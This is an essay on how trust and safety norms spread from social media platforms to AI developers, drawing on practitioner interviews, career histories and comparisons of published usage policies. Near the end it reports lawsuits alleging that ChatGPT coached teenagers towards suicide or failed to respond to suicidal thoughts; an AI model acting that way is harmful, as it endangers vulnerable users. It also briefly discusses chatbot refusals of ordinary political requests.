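If employees carry safety norms from one company to the next, some of them should be able to describe how. Since 2023, researchers have published five studies based on interviews or workshops with trust and safety practitioners. The studies had 183 participants in total, though some people may have been counted more than once because the field is small. The researchers mostly asked about stress, layoffs, motives and the failings of moderation, so participants usually mentioned norms moving between companies only in passing. Job advertisements and the careers of a few prominent people provide some further evidence.

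### Testimony about the first large platforms

The most direct testimony comes from the History of Trust and Safety project, an oral history that the professional association's sister foundation runs. One practitioner told the project that the field had followed the early, larger companies, sometimes on purpose and sometimes without meaning to. In this account, ideas moved only from those companies to others. Shulruff and colleagues quote the practitioner as saying that, as people resigned or lost their jobs, the "indoctrinated ways of those companies" were "getting carried off to other companies".

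This is one person's view of a whole industry, and the quotation includes no particular rule or tool. The practitioner spoke only of "other companies", which Shulruff and colleagues interpret as including start-ups and vendors. Their interpretation is reasonable, given how many vendors former platform employees founded. The word "indoctrinated" suggests that the practitioner saw these methods more as habits people had absorbed than as lessons they had tested.

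Another interviewee said that the early companies had worked out ways to expand and outsource moderation, and that later companies found it operationally difficult to do things differently. As an example, the interviewee described PhotoDNA, Microsoft's software for recognising known images of child abuse, as a precursor to the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body through which companies share digital fingerprints of terrorist material. If that is right, companies took a method used for child abuse images and applied it to material that is much harder to judge.

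But companies could have developed the same method independently. A practitioner whom Shulruff and Menking call Josh recalled that, in about 2014 and 2015, users uploaded new copies of Islamic State execution videos as fast as his team removed old ones. He thought a thousand more moderators would not have caught them all, so the team asked the company's engineers for a tool that would find every copy of a video at once. Any team with this problem would probably want such a tool, even if no colleague had used one for child safety. An existing tool would still have made the engineers' choice easier, so both accounts may be partly true.

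Companies could also learn from one another without exchanging staff. *Not Quite the Wild West, Not Entirely Black Boxes* (Shulruff, 2024) draws on the same oral history to describe at least two decades of joint work by platforms, government agencies, journalists, academics and civil society groups on fraud, spam, child abuse material and extremism. Practitioners in the project also mentioned book clubs and a curriculum that volunteers write through the professional association. A policy manager at an AI developer might therefore use a Facebook method they read about in the curriculum without ever having worked with anyone from Facebook.

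### Who agreed to talk

Shulruff and Menking interviewed 47 people as part of the same project between June 2023 and July 2024. They invited people at industry events and then used snowball sampling, in which each interviewee suggests others. Thirty-five of the 47 lived in North America. Seven were working as consultants, and three had experience at an outsourcing contractor or other vendor. All but two still worked in the technology sector, in trust and safety or a closely related field.

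Snowball sampling is a sensible way to reach people who are wary of strangers, but it is poorly suited to this question. Interviewees recommend people they know, often former colleagues, so the sample will probably have more shared history and agreement than the field as a whole. It also misses most people who have left the field. Someone who quit because a large platform's methods seemed wrong might have given a very different account of how those methods spread.

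Blackwell brought 33 people together in six online workshops in June and July 2022. They listed obstacles to good moderation, mapped how it currently works, and then redesigned it as if money and technology were no constraint. The group included academics, campaigners, a journalist and volunteer moderators as well as company staff. Blackwell mainly approached industry participants she already knew, because taking part could put their jobs at risk. She describes the group as largely Western, white and highly educated, and notes that it lacked the outsourced workers with the least secure jobs.

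Shulruff and Menking summarise the other three studies: Moran, Schafer and colleagues' *The End of Trust and Safety?* (2025); Denyer Willis's *"Trust and Safety"* (2023); and Weigl and Bodó (2025), in *Trust and Safety*.

| Study | Participants | Main finding on staff |
|---|---|---|
| Denyer Willis | 64 interviewees, plus observation of a group that crossed company lines | Staff are primarily oriented towards protecting their companies |
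| Shulruff and Menking | 47 current or former practitioners, mostly managers and directors | The most common motive is protecting users |
| Blackwell | 33 workshop participants from industry, universities and civil society | Business incentives and global scale undermine safety work |
| Moran and colleagues | 20 practitioners in gaming, marketplaces and AI platforms | Extreme content, insecure jobs and public misunderstanding harm staff wellbeing |
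| Weigl and Bodó | 19 people, from moderators to executives, some outside platforms | Staff lack the visibility, resources and authority their role requires |

These studies contain little about AI developers. Blackwell's workshops took place before the release of ChatGPT, and Shulruff and Menking say that their interviews, which ended in summer 2024, do not reflect the changes generative AI has brought to the work. Moran and colleagues interviewed people from AI platforms, but there cannot have been many, since the 20 interviewees were spread over three industries.

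### Protecting users or protecting the company

Denyer Willis contends that trust and safety staff mainly try to protect their companies. Shulruff and Menking disagree. In their interviews, the wish to protect users and make the online and offline worlds safer was "far and away" the most common reason people gave for doing the work. Other common reasons were the intellectual challenge, the quality of their colleagues and the chance to affect millions of people.

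Whether staff care mostly about protecting the company or its users affects what they would take to a new employer. Staff who have learned to protect a company will know which practices prevent lawsuits and bad press, but they may overlook harms that cause neither, possibly at several companies in succession. Staff who care mostly about users have more reason to notice that a familiar method is failing and to warn their new colleagues.

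Shulruff and Menking's method is probably biased towards the more flattering answer. People who accept an invitation to discuss their profession tend to think well of it, and few would say they went into child safety to reduce their employer's legal costs. Denyer Willis also observed practitioners, which may reveal priorities they would not mention in an interview. Still, the 47 were not all idealistic. One called himself a "mercenary" who sold his time to do a task. Another had believed that his team was pushing society forward, but concluded that it did so only as long as the business benefited.

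The two findings are also less contradictory than they seem, because one is about why people do the job and the other is about what the job achieves. Someone who joined a company to protect children may spend most of the week on documents that protect the company. Often these aims don't conflict. For example, a rule against scams helps both users and the company.

In Blackwell's workshops, Anne Disabato, a former product manager at Facebook and Twitter, recalled foreign governments asking her employer to take down "fake accounts" that really belonged to their critics. Leaders sometimes told staff to comply to appease the government. She said the staff were always morally conflicted about this because they felt it went against their team's purpose. Her account fits both Shulruff and Menking's view of the staff's motives and Denyer Willis's view of whom the work protected. An employee who went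 through this might join the next company determined to resist such requests, or might arrive knowing how to handle them quietly.

### How much a newcomer can change

Employees who bring good ideas to a new company still need the authority to put them into practice, and Weigl and Bodó doubt that many have it. They find that trust and safety largely lacks "facework", the sociological term for how an institution earns trust through people who visibly represent it. Staff are not visible or powerful enough to play that role, and many companies are now giving their work a lower priority.

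Even senior staff can be overruled. Del Harvey, a former vice president at Twitter, told Blackwell's workshop that the chief executive, Dick Costolo, had once heard from his friends that Twitter did not need its Block feature, only Mute. Harvey, who had more experience of abuse than those friends, told him it was the dumbest idea and would end in tears for many people. But the decision was Costolo's, and Twitter went ahead with the change, which lasted about six hours.

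Staff may have had more influence a few years ago. In a Tech Policy Press essay, Jackson recalls a 2020 phone call in which Mark Zuckerberg told President Trump "I have a staff problem", meaning the employees who wanted Facebook to act on one of Trump's posts. Two years later, many of those employees no longer worked there. Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025) cites Moran and colleagues' finding that rolling layoffs have made these careers even more precarious, and adds that platforms have withdrawn policies as well as staff. Layoffs may therefore spread people widely but leave each person less able to insist on anything.

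A newcomer also has to turn principles into procedures. One of Blackwell's anonymous participants described a gap between "policy and protocol". The policy states what a company considers harmful, while the protocol is the series of steps that thousands of reviewers follow, which can depart slightly or substantially from the policy's intention. A policy manager can bring that intention to a new job, but the steps depend on the new company's product, review screens and contractors. Two companies with the same former Facebook employee in charge might therefore treat the same post differently.

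Practitioners told Shulruff and Menking that outside vendors, automation and regulatory compliance were leaving teams less autonomy and less room for creative solutions.

At start-ups, by contrast, Shulruff and Menking's interviewees said that people fill many roles and the work divides into specialities only later. The first trust and safety hire may write the rules, answer complaints and choose the vendor. Personal experience probably has the best chance of shaping a company's rules at a start-up, and the early AI developers were start-ups.

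Where people work also affects their influence. Companies opened offices around the world to get local knowledge and round-the-clock coverage, but senior posts often stayed in the United States. An interviewee with experience of Indian offices said that staff there had three or four hours of overlap with American colleagues, even if they worked late, and little access to decision-makers. A director in the United States is therefore more likely than a colleague in India to turn what they know into a rule, and to leave for an influential job elsewhere.

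The movement of staff between companies has not produced agreement. One workshop participant, a researcher, told Blackwell that the large companies kept hiring from one another because there were never enough experienced people. Yet a research manager at Meta said that neither experts nor users agreed on what an adequate system would be, and others complained that companies defined harassment differently. Participants thought the rules shared an outlook, which they described as Western and mostly American. Staff who change companies may therefore spread a general view of which harms matter without spreading common definitions. The companies may also have shared this outlook before staff moved between them, because they recruited from the same places to begin with.

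### Job histories and job advertisements

Blackwell's participants listed their employers, which gives a small sample of moves between companies. Four of the 33 had worked at both Facebook and Twitter. Others had worked at Facebook and TikTok, Facebook and Google, or Microsoft and Meta. One had started at an outsourcing contractor, handling trust and safety for Airbnb, and went on to Discord, Lyft and then Discord again. Blackwell herself worked at Facebook and Twitter, then at two social media start-ups, and now runs trust and safety operations at Mozilla.

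These career histories show many moves between consumer platforms. They show almost nothing about moves to vendors or AI developers, because nobody in the group listed a moderation software vendor, OpenAI or Anthropic as an employer. Blackwell had met many of the industry participants through her own jobs, so it is not surprising that Facebook and Twitter appear so often.

Job advertisements avoid that problem, at least for people recruited in public. The analysis that found a shift in hiring to newer companies between August 2021 and May 2023 probably uses a collection of job postings that Shulruff describes on a project page, *Trust & Safety*. She gathered more than 100 postings between autumn 2021 and spring 2022, and continued until she had just over 300. OpenAI was among the employers.

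If this is the collection behind the finding, it averages about 14 postings a month, so a few companies starting or stopping a recruitment drive could change the result. Newer companies' share of postings can also rise without those companies hiring more. For example, if large companies advertise ten jobs a month and newer ones five, the newer companies have a third of the postings. If the large companies cut back to four, that share rises to more than half, although the newer companies still advertise five. The period includes the layoffs and hiring freezes of late 2022, which may account for part of the change.

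Job advertisements also don't show who was hired. A new company may have hired a Facebook veteran, a social worker or a recent graduate. Shulruff excluded jobs at outsourcing contractors, so the collection covers only part of the vendor market. The finding is consistent with experienced staff spreading into younger firms, but the evidence doesn't support a much stronger conclusion.

Shulruff noticed another kind of movement in 2021, when technology companies were recruiting many of her civil society colleagues as specialists in gender-based violence, hate crimes and human rights. Five of the 47 practitioners in the later interviews also mentioned earlier jobs in civil society. People like these bring norms into the industry from outside, and the companies that hire them may become alike because they all listened to the same campaign groups, even if no large platform was involved.

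### Three careers

Dave Willner is the best-known example of someone taking platform experience to an AI developer. He joined Facebook in 2008 and helped write its first systematic content rules. Before that, according to Kate Klonick's *The New Governors* (2017), moderators had a short list of things to remove and advice to take down whatever made them feel bad. That guidance can work for a handful of people who sit together and share a sense of what is offensive, but not for thousands of strangers, so Willner and his colleagues had to spell out what they meant. He later worked on policy at Airbnb, advised OpenAI as a consultant, and became its head of trust and safety in early 2022. He left in July 2023 and later co-founded Zentropi, a vendor whose software labels content according to rules the customer writes.

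He most plausibly carried from job to job the skill of turning a vague sense of harm into written rules that someone else can apply. A contractor's moderators applied them at Facebook, and a language model applies them at Zentropi. Writing such rules would be good practice in most places, even if companies forbid different things. The contents of Facebook's rules are harder to reuse, because a home-rental service and an image generator face different questions.

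If a researcher found a Facebook category in OpenAI's early rules, Willner might have brought it, but so might any other former Facebook employee. Someone who had never worked at Facebook could also have copied it from the detailed enforcement guidelines the company published in 2018. A draft that Willner wrote at OpenAI, with comments explaining his choices, would be much better evidence than his employment history, but such documents seldom leave a company.

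Andrea Vallone moved directly from OpenAI to Anthropic. At OpenAI she led model policy, the work of deciding how a model should behave in sensitive situations, including when ChatGPT's users show signs of emotional distress. In January 2026 she joined Anthropic to work on alignment, the effort to make models act as their developers intend. The two jobs are much more alike than in Willner's case, because both companies offer the public a general-purpose chatbot.

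Her move could quickly spread a good method, along with knowledge of failed approaches, which companies seldom publish. It could equally lead two of the largest developers to share an untested assumption about when a model should stop the conversation and recommend a helpline. The move alone does not show that either happened. Anthropic already had staff working on such conversations before she arrived, and OpenAI had published some of its approach, so even a clear change in Claude's answers during 2026 could have several explanations.

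Vinay Rao appears to have moved from trust and safety at Anthropic to ROOST, a nonprofit that develops free safety tools, where he was chief technology officer by late 2025. In principle, his experience could influence more companies there than at a single developer, because every company that installs a tool gets its designers' decisions. But a chief technology officer works with other engineers and outside contributors, so one would still have to show which decisions were his.

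### What practitioners may not say

The best evidence that a rule had moved from one company to another would be an internal document from each and a person who had worked on both. Non-disclosure agreements usually cover such documents, so Shulruff and Menking avoided questions that might lead interviewees to break their contracts, and asked about experience across a career instead of a current employer's business. They were right to do so, but it means they did not ask for the details that would show whether a rule had moved. An employee who had taken a confidential rulebook to a competitor would have even more reason not to mention it.

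Employment strongly affected whether Blackwell's participants would speak under their own names. Sixteen of the 33 agreed to be identified, and only one of those was working for a major technology company at the time. Of the 17 who stayed anonymous, 11 were full-time employees of such companies. The people with the most recent knowledge were the least willing to be named, and outsiders cannot check an anonymous participant's account against their career history.

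Silence is poor evidence of agreement, because practitioners may object to a norm their companies share without saying so where a researcher could record it. Platformer's *Trust and safety workers on why they're not speaking out* (2025) followed up on the writer's earlier question about why no leader in the field seemed to have resigned publicly over companies' reversals on hate speech and misinformation. The question drew more responses than almost any other edition of the newsletter, including dozens from readers with something to add.

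### Visa restrictions since late 2025

American immigration policy has made some of these moves harder. In December 2025 Reuters reported that the State Department had sent a cable telling consular officers to check the CVs and LinkedIn profiles of applicants for H-1B visas, which American companies use to hire skilled workers from abroad. Officers were to look for work in areas such as content moderation, fact-checking, compliance and online safety, and to refuse anyone they found responsible for, or complicit in, censoring protected expression in the United States. Later that month the department barred five Europeans from the country, including Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, and the heads of groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation.

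The restriction exists, but the instruction to officers does not show how many people they have turned away. Some of the effect probably comes from people who never apply or employers who decide a foreign candidate is too risky. Workers already in the United States can usually change employers without a new visa, though they may need one to return from their next trip abroad. Americans moving from a platform to a vendor or AI developer do not face this obstacle.

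Visa restrictions are therefore most likely to keep out people with experience moderating content in other countries and languages, which practitioners already say the American offices lack. Companies can still hire these people elsewhere or buy their knowledge from a vendor. A specialist in London who cannot get a visa to join an AI developer in San Francisco could work for a British supplier and advise that developer along with several of its competitors.

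## What comparisons of written safety rules show

Practitioners could not show researchers their employers' internal rulebooks, but companies publish shorter versions for users, which anyone can compare. If staff, consultants and vendors carry safety norms between companies, the published rules should share categories and perhaps even phrases. But companies may also forbid the same things because they had the same reasons to.

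### Twelve livestreaming platforms

Hallinan, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Priorities and exclusions within Trust and Safety industry standards*, compared the community guidelines of 12 livestreaming platforms with a list of abuse types from TSPA, the field's professional association. They used the list as their coding scheme, so they started with its categories and looked for them in each platform's rules. A platform can lack a rule for one of the categories, or it can have a rule that fits none of them. The second kind of mismatch is more informative, because it shows problems that the list's writers either did not think of or did not consider part of their field.

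*Introduction to Trust & Safety*, a teaching deck by François, Olaizola Rosenblat and Soeth, uses the same seven groups as the association's list and places 24 kinds of abuse under them. Violent and criminal behaviour includes terrorism, child abuse and human trafficking. User safety covers self-harm, harassment and dangerous misinformation. The other five groups are regulated goods and services; offensive content, such as slurs and pornography; "scaled abuse", such as spam; deception and fraud; and rules specific to one community, such as word limits.

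Hallinan and colleagues found that the list matched the platforms' rules well overall, especially at Twitch and YouTube. It covered only part of the rules at adult camming sites, where performers stream sexual shows to paying viewers, and at AfreecaTV, a Korean livestreaming service. They conclude that people in the field have a narrow idea of which companies belong to it, and want academics and practitioners to broaden the discussion.

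Twitch and YouTube already had long rulebooks when TSPA published its list in 2021, so the close fit does not mean that they took their rules from it. Volunteers from the field wrote the list, and those who had worked at large platforms would naturally describe the kinds of rules they knew. TSPA credits Dave Willner, for example, who had helped write Facebook's first systematic rules, with co-writing the first version of the policy chapter.

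The poor fit elsewhere matters more to a company that uses the list as a starting point. The association's scheme puts nudity under offensive and objectionable content, but a camming site sells nudity. It presumably needs detailed rules on checking performers' ages, consent and what paying viewers may ask for, and a category designed to keep nudity out won't help much with those. The AfreecaTV result is harder to interpret because AfreecaTV is the only Korean service among the 12. The mismatch could come from Korean law, Korean users or the company's business model.

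Twitch also says in its *Community Guidelines* that it regularly reviews the rules with streamers, moderators and external safety and policy experts. The consultancy BSR, in its *Twitch Human Rights Impact Assessment*, judged the company's way of making rules "thoughtful, robust" and consistent with key elements of human rights guidance. That judgment doesn't show whether an adviser ever supplied a rule.

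### Platform categories in AI developers' rules

AI developers publish usage policies, which tell customers what they may not do with a model. In 2024 Kevin Klyman compared the policies of 30 developers and found 127 distinct restrictions. The number and type of restrictions varied widely between developers, who rarely disclosed how they enforced them. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded*, which Klyman co-wrote the same year, sorted the policies of 16 companies and eight government policies into 314 kinds of risk. Companies look much more alike under a dozen broad headings than under 314 narrow ones, so whether their rules seem to have converged depends partly on how finely researchers categorize them.

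The table compares the association's list with OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) and Meta's policy for its Llama 4 models (2025). OpenAI's current rules took effect on 20 November 2026 and Anthropic's on 12 November, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page that tracks changes to Anthropic's policy. The last column is a harm taxonomy, a list of categories of harmful content or conduct. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, published it in 2024 for a safety test called AILuminate. The table's headings are broad, and "Yes" means that the document names the subject as forbidden, abusive or hazardous.

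| Subject | Association's list | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta (Llama 4) | MLCommons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Terrorism and violence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Suicide and self-harm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fraud | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hate | Yes | Hate-based violence | Yes | Yes | Discrimination, harassment | Yes |
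| Sexual content about consenting adults | Yes | No general ban | Yes | Yes | Solicitation only | Yes |
| Elections and politics | Disinformation campaigns | Campaigning, interference | Deception, disruption | Misleading claims | Disinformation | No |
| Developing weapons | Bomb-making instructions | Yes | Yes | In its Gemini guidelines | Yes | Indiscriminate weapons |
| Expert advice, high-stakes decisions | No | Need a professional or human review | Need a qualified reviewer | Need human supervision | No unlicensed practice | Yes |
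| Bypassing a model's safeguards | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The older categories carried over almost completely, as did some of the field's preferred vocabulary. In its glossary, TSPA discourages "child porn" and "revenge porn". It objects to "child porn" because the phrase suggests an equivalence with material involving consenting adults and understates the abuse. OpenAI and Anthropic write "child sexual abuse material", and both, like Google, describe intimate images as "non-consensual". This looks like a good professional norm spreading, although charities, police forces and legislators had also been promoting the same terms.

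Google gives a simpler explanation for its own rules in *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app*, which credits expertise and processes that Google developed over years on its other products. A company with its own video platform and search engine can adapt its existing categories for a chatbot without hiring an outside firm.

Other rules have no real precedent on the association's list. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train other models. Google forbids passing off generated content as purely human work in order to deceive (quoted in ConductAtlas' *Google Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*). Anthropic bans "sustained and needless" cruelty towards its models. In August 2025, Anthropic also announced changes to its rules on cybersecurity and on models that act for a user. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) linked the changes to rapid advances in the technology,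 feedback, regulation and enforcement priorities.

Some familiar categories cover different things in AI rules. On a marketplace, the problem with weapons is usually their sale, so the association's list puts them under regulated goods. Anthropic's rule covers designing and testing weapons, including modifying a pathogen so that it spreads more easily or resists treatment. A moderator with ten years' experience of removing gun listings would need a biologist's help with much of that rule.

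The clearest disagreements are between OpenAI and Anthropic, even though former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic and the two compete for the same staff. Anthropic bans sexually explicit content, including erotic chats. OpenAI's usage policy forbids sexual violence, non-consensual content and anything sexual involving minors, but has no general ban on sexual material about adults. OpenAI prohibits political campaigning and lobbying, whereas Anthropic's election rules are about deception, intimidation and disruption. Companies with a common background can evidently still disagree about sex and politics, where customers and executives have strong views.

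### Self-harm in each document

Suicide and self-harm appears in all six columns, so it is a good category to compare across documents. François and colleagues say that on a platform it covers, for example, stating an intention to self-harm, encouraging self-harm, and giving instructions for it. A user who posts about wanting to die needs help more than a penalty. TSPA describes platforms showing such users helpline information and contacting the authorities when someone is at imminent risk.

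The AI developers all forbid encouraging or assisting self-harm. Google's policy bans content that "facilitates self-harm", and its Gemini guidelines rule out instructions for suicide and self-harm, "including eating disorders". OpenAI bans promoting or facilitating "suicide, self-harm, or disordered eating". Anthropic has a separate rule on eating disorders, which mentions requests for ways to restrict food or purge, and another against presenting weight as a measure of a person's worth.

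An older version of Anthropic's policy told users not to "encourage or engage in any form of self-harm". Under a literal reading, someone who was hurting themselves and came to the chatbot to talk about it could be breaking the rule. The current rule prohibits promoting, facilitating or glamorising self-harm, as well as asking how to hide it from others. Clinicians, former platform staff or Anthropic's own observations of how people used the product could have prompted the change.

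The examples François and colleagues give don't mention eating disorders, so the developers may have taken the connection between eating disorders and self-harm from somewhere else. OpenAI's 2022 moderation tool gave "suicide, cutting, and eating disorders" as examples of self-harm. Meta used the same five words in its policy for Llama 2 in 2023 and kept them for Llama 4. Law is one possible source, but AI developers were making the connection before the UK's Online Safety Act passed in 2023. Since July 2025, the Act has required platforms to keep eating disorder content, and content that encourages suicide or self-harm, away from under-18s, as the Welsh Government's *Inappropriate, illegal or offensive content* explains.

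That match is the strongest sign of copying in any of these documents. Meta could have taken the phrase from OpenAI, or both could have taken it from an older platform rule. OpenAI's text was public, so Meta's lawyers could have found it without help from a vendor or a former OpenAI employee.

OpenAI's rules for teenagers may also show the influence of social media. They ban promoting "dangerous challenges" to minors. Such challenges, in which people film a stunt and dare others to repeat it, are mainly a social media problem. François and colleagues use the same phrase in their list of platform abuses. But the Online Safety Act also counts dangerous stunts and challenges as harmful to children, so OpenAI could have got the idea from former platform staff or from a lawyer reading the Act.

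### A glossary and a standard for procedures

The industry has also tried to agree on what its terms mean. The Digital Trust and Safety Partnership (DTSP), whose members are companies, began work on a glossary in early 2022 and published it in 2023. Badiei, Feerst and Sullivan write in *Toward a Common Baseline Understanding of Trust and Safety Terminology* that they consulted existing glossaries for it, including TSPA's and those of two vendors, ActiveFence and Tremau. Feerst, a former practitioner, edited the definitions. The team interviewed industry leaders, asked member companies to review the drafts and invited public comment.

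The glossary records how practitioners use a term, not how they should use it. This approach led a Canadian legal clinic to object that the draft definition of copyright seemed to favour rightsholders over the public. The team accepted many of the clinic's suggested changes and added a note on the influence of American copyright law. Badiei and colleagues also acknowledge that starting in English may reinforce the neglect of other languages, but English was the working language of the companies they described.

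During drafting, many definitions grew into long paragraphs as the team added examples and exceptions for particular products and countries. After the public consultation, the team cut each definition to one or two sentences and moved the rest into a commentary. Badiei and colleagues report that shorter definitions brought more agreement. They also suit a new employee who needs to know what a word means. But part of the consensus came from moving the disputed details out of the definitions, so two companies can accept the same definition of hate speech while removing very different posts.

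The partnership took a similar approach to good practice. DTSP's *Best Practices Framework* contains five commitments. Companies agree to consider risks when they develop products, have an explainable process for making rules, enforce those rules, assess and improve their methods, and publish their policies and report on what they do. The framework gives 35 examples of suitable practices, such as involving the trust and safety team early in product development. It doesn't list harms that every company must forbid, so a camming site and a children's game could both follow it.

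DTSP based the Safe Framework, its method for assessing companies, on these commitments, and the framework became an international standard in 2025. Tews (2026), in *Building a Global Standard for Trust and Safety*, argues that such a standard is vital because organisations and agencies had adopted their own, often clashing, versions. A standard for procedures is less likely than a standard list of harms to make every company miss the same abuse. It could still lead companies to produce similar paperwork, particularly if vendors start selling ready-made evidence of compliance. The framework mentions hiring outside teams to assess risks and deciding whether to build or buy tools.

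Shared terms and procedures are most useful to companies that have none of their own. TSPA's *Trust & Safety Curriculum* offers start-ups a baseline for writing policies and hiring their first staff. A three-person team that has never handled a suicide threat is probably better off using TSPA's categories than quickly inventing its own, even if TSPA's reflect the experience of much larger companies.

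### Safety against free expression

Del Campo and Álvarez Ugarte argue in *Trust and Safety's Blindspots* (2025) that the field favours safety over competing goals, chiefly freedom of expression. They run CELE, an Argentine research centre on freedom of expression. During the glossary's public consultation, CELE had warned that calling trust and safety a discipline could wrongly suggest broad agreement about which problems it should address.

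They trace the bias to law and business incentives. Section 230 left companies free to ban much more than the law required. Broad bans reduced their legal risk in countries with weaker protection, were easier to enforce worldwide, and reassured advertisers and mainstream users. They cite rules against showing female nipples as an example. Legislators then built on these practices, and in this account a commercial preference for inoffensive content became part of a legal duty. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, companies now present their trust and safety programmes as the legally required response to the risks they report.

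Del Campo and Álvarez Ugarte compare the result with the law of the Inter-American human rights system, whose court and commission apply the American Convention on Human Rights of 1969. Article 13 prohibits prior censorship, or stopping expression before it reaches the public. Restrictions on speech must be clear and precise, but platforms' rules are often vague and change frequently. Political speech has special protection. Under the commission's prevailing interpretation, states may restrict hateful speech only if it is linked to violence or to calls for imminent lawless action. Platforms usually forbid much more, and in this respect are closer to European law.

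That last point complicates the Atlantic Council's conclusion that the field's standards rest overwhelmingly on American values. An American company's hate speech rule may be stricter than American constitutional law and still be foreign to Latin America.

The convention was written for states, which limits the argument's legal force. Del Campo and Álvarez Ugarte accept that nobody has settled whether a private company's moderation can amount to prior censorship. They expect Latin American judges to hold companies to these standards eventually, because many countries in the region apply constitutional rights to disputes between private parties.

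Among the AI developers' rules, OpenAI's ban on political campaigning is easy to criticize, because an honest candidate in Buenos Aires could break it by asking ChatGPT to write a leaflet. Anthropic's rules against deceiving voters or suppressing turnout would be easier to defend. A chatbot's refusal also resembles prior censorship more than deleting a published post does, because it comes before the leaflet exists. But the candidate can still write the leaflet without help.

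DTSP's definition of trust and safety includes advocating for users' rights, and its framework refers to free expression and international human rights standards. The Atlantic Council also named protecting rights and mitigating harm as a trade-off within the field, so practitioners are aware of the problem. But DTSP defines the risks its framework covers as harmful content or behaviour that a company's own policies prohibit, so an over-broad policy that silences legitimate speakers would not naturally count as a risk. Users can appeal, but appeals usually address whether a moderator applied the rule correctly, not whether the company should have the rule. Del Campo and Álvarez Ugarte are right about this asymmetry, although they do not measure how much legitimate speech it suppresses.

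They want the field to adopt freedom and pluralism as explicit goals, and they accept that more harm would probably follow. People would need better tools for blocking abusive users, and companies could still punish harassment severely.

In *Advancing Trust & Safety*, written for the children's rights group 5Rights, Evans (2025) worries that safety staff have too little power. Evans, who once worked at TikTok, draws on testimony from current and former practitioners, including whistleblowers, who describe repeatedly having to argue for safety in companies whose systems favour profit. With agreed professional standards, they could rely on more than personal persuasion when a chief executive wants to remove a safety feature.

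Beyond a shared vocabulary, the proposal would give staff a formal duty to act in the interests of society and users, even against the company's commercial interest. They could delay or withdraw a product, including an AI system, if the company had not dealt with its risks. The head of trust and safety would report directly to the chief executive, and the company would keep written records of advice that its leaders rejected. A company cutting safety staff would have to assess the risk and tell the regulator.

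Evans makes a good case that staff lack authority, but has less evidence that a written standard would give it to them. A company could adopt the standard and still promote people who never invoke it. Records of rejected advice look more promising, because regulators and courts could examine them after a failure.

Evans wants safety measures to have the same status as other business goals. Whether this would worsen the bias that Del Campo and Álvarez Ugarte describe depends on what staff have a duty to prevent. If the measures count only abuse that the company missed, staff will have a strong reason to use their new power to refuse more requests. If the measures also count legitimate speech that the company wrongly blocked, that power could help an employee get an over-broad rule changed.

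### Other sources of similar wording

Most similarities between AI developers' policies are weak evidence that the developers influenced one another. They would all ban child sexual abuse material without anyone's advice. The Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network's *Typology of Content* connects that category to international treaties, including the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which sets the age limit at 18. OpenAI and Anthropic use the same age. Stronger evidence of a connection would be a shared unusual phrase, or a rule that made sense on a social network but makes little sense for a chatbot.

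OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies share some unusual phrases with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI forbids inferring people's emotions in workplaces and educational settings, except for medical or safety reasons, and predicting crimes solely from someone's traits or profile. Anthropic forbids using biometric data to infer a specific list of characteristics, including race, trade union membership, philosophical beliefs and sex life. The Act prohibits all these practices in very similar words. OpenAI's changelog for 29 January 2025 records that the company clarified "prohibitions under applicable laws", four days before those parts of the Act began to apply. Someone who compared the two policies without knowing the Act might have attributed their similarities to a shared consultant.

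App stores can have a similar effect. François and colleagues list technical gatekeepers' standards, such as Apple's rules for apps, among the forces that drive trust and safety. Apple requires apps with user-generated content to filter objectionable material and let users report it, so start-ups that want to be on the iPhone may write similar reporting rules at about the same time. Advertisers can also push platforms towards similar rules on hate speech, though they probably have less influence on OpenAI and Anthropic, which depend mainly on subscriptions and business customers.

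Companies can copy public safety rules directly, but a vendor can make this easier. ActiveFence has compared the largest platforms' policies on subjects including child safety and election disinformation, and it offers the results to companies that are writing their own policies. A start-up that follows this advice could end up with a rule close to YouTube's without reading YouTube's guidelines. This is good evidence that a vendor offers to spread the large platforms' norms, but it doesn't show how many companies accept the offer.

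Dated versions of a policy can rule out some explanations for its rules. OpenAI's changelog begins in February 2021, when the company clarified that customers could not build tools for generating tweets or Instagram posts. At that stage OpenAI was mainly deciding which applications to approve. It added content guidelines in November 2021, a few months before Willner became its head of trust and safety, so he cannot have introduced them in that role, though he could have contributed as a consultant. OpenAI merged its content and use rules in February 2023, while he held the job. The merger fits his experience, but it would also have been an obvious way to simplify two overlapping documents.

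### From written rule to enforcement

Identical rules can produce different results because companies enforce them differently. According to TSPA, some companies act only when a user reports something, while others search for violations with automated tools. The choice depends on money, the law, the kind of abuse and how much privacy users expect. Penalties also vary, from a warning label to a permanent ban.

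A comparison of AI developers' public policies describes their default rules, but a hospital, an army and a student may each face different restrictions when using the same model. Anthropic notes that its real-time safeguards may block requests that do not break its usage policy. It also offers adjusted safeguards to some cybersecurity and life sciences users, and may tailor restrictions in contracts with governments. OpenAI grants exceptions to approved partners case by case.

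The wording can also change while the practice stays the same. Google rewrote its AI policy in December 2024, but said in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that it was adding no new policies and would enforce the existing ones as before. A researcher counting newly listed harms would still have recorded a change.

Self-harm shows how far results can fall short of written rules. OpenAI prohibited promoting it years before several families brought wrongful-death suits over ChatGPT. *New ChatGPT rules target self-harm and sexual role play* (Gülen, 2025) reports that the suits allege the chatbot coached teenagers towards suicide or failed to respond properly when they expressed suicidal thoughts. The courts have to decide whether that is true, but a usage policy could not have prevented the alleged conduct, because such a policy tells customers how to behave, and a despairing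 teenager who confides in a chatbot is not misusing it.

The field's older categories are a poor guide here because TSPA wrote them, in *Creating and Enforcing Policy*, mainly for content that users generate, not for the replies of a company's own model. OpenAI made its changes for 13- to 17-year-olds in a separate document, the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should respond. Anyone comparing only usage policies would miss those changes and might conclude that the industry had overlooked a danger that at least one developer was trying to address.

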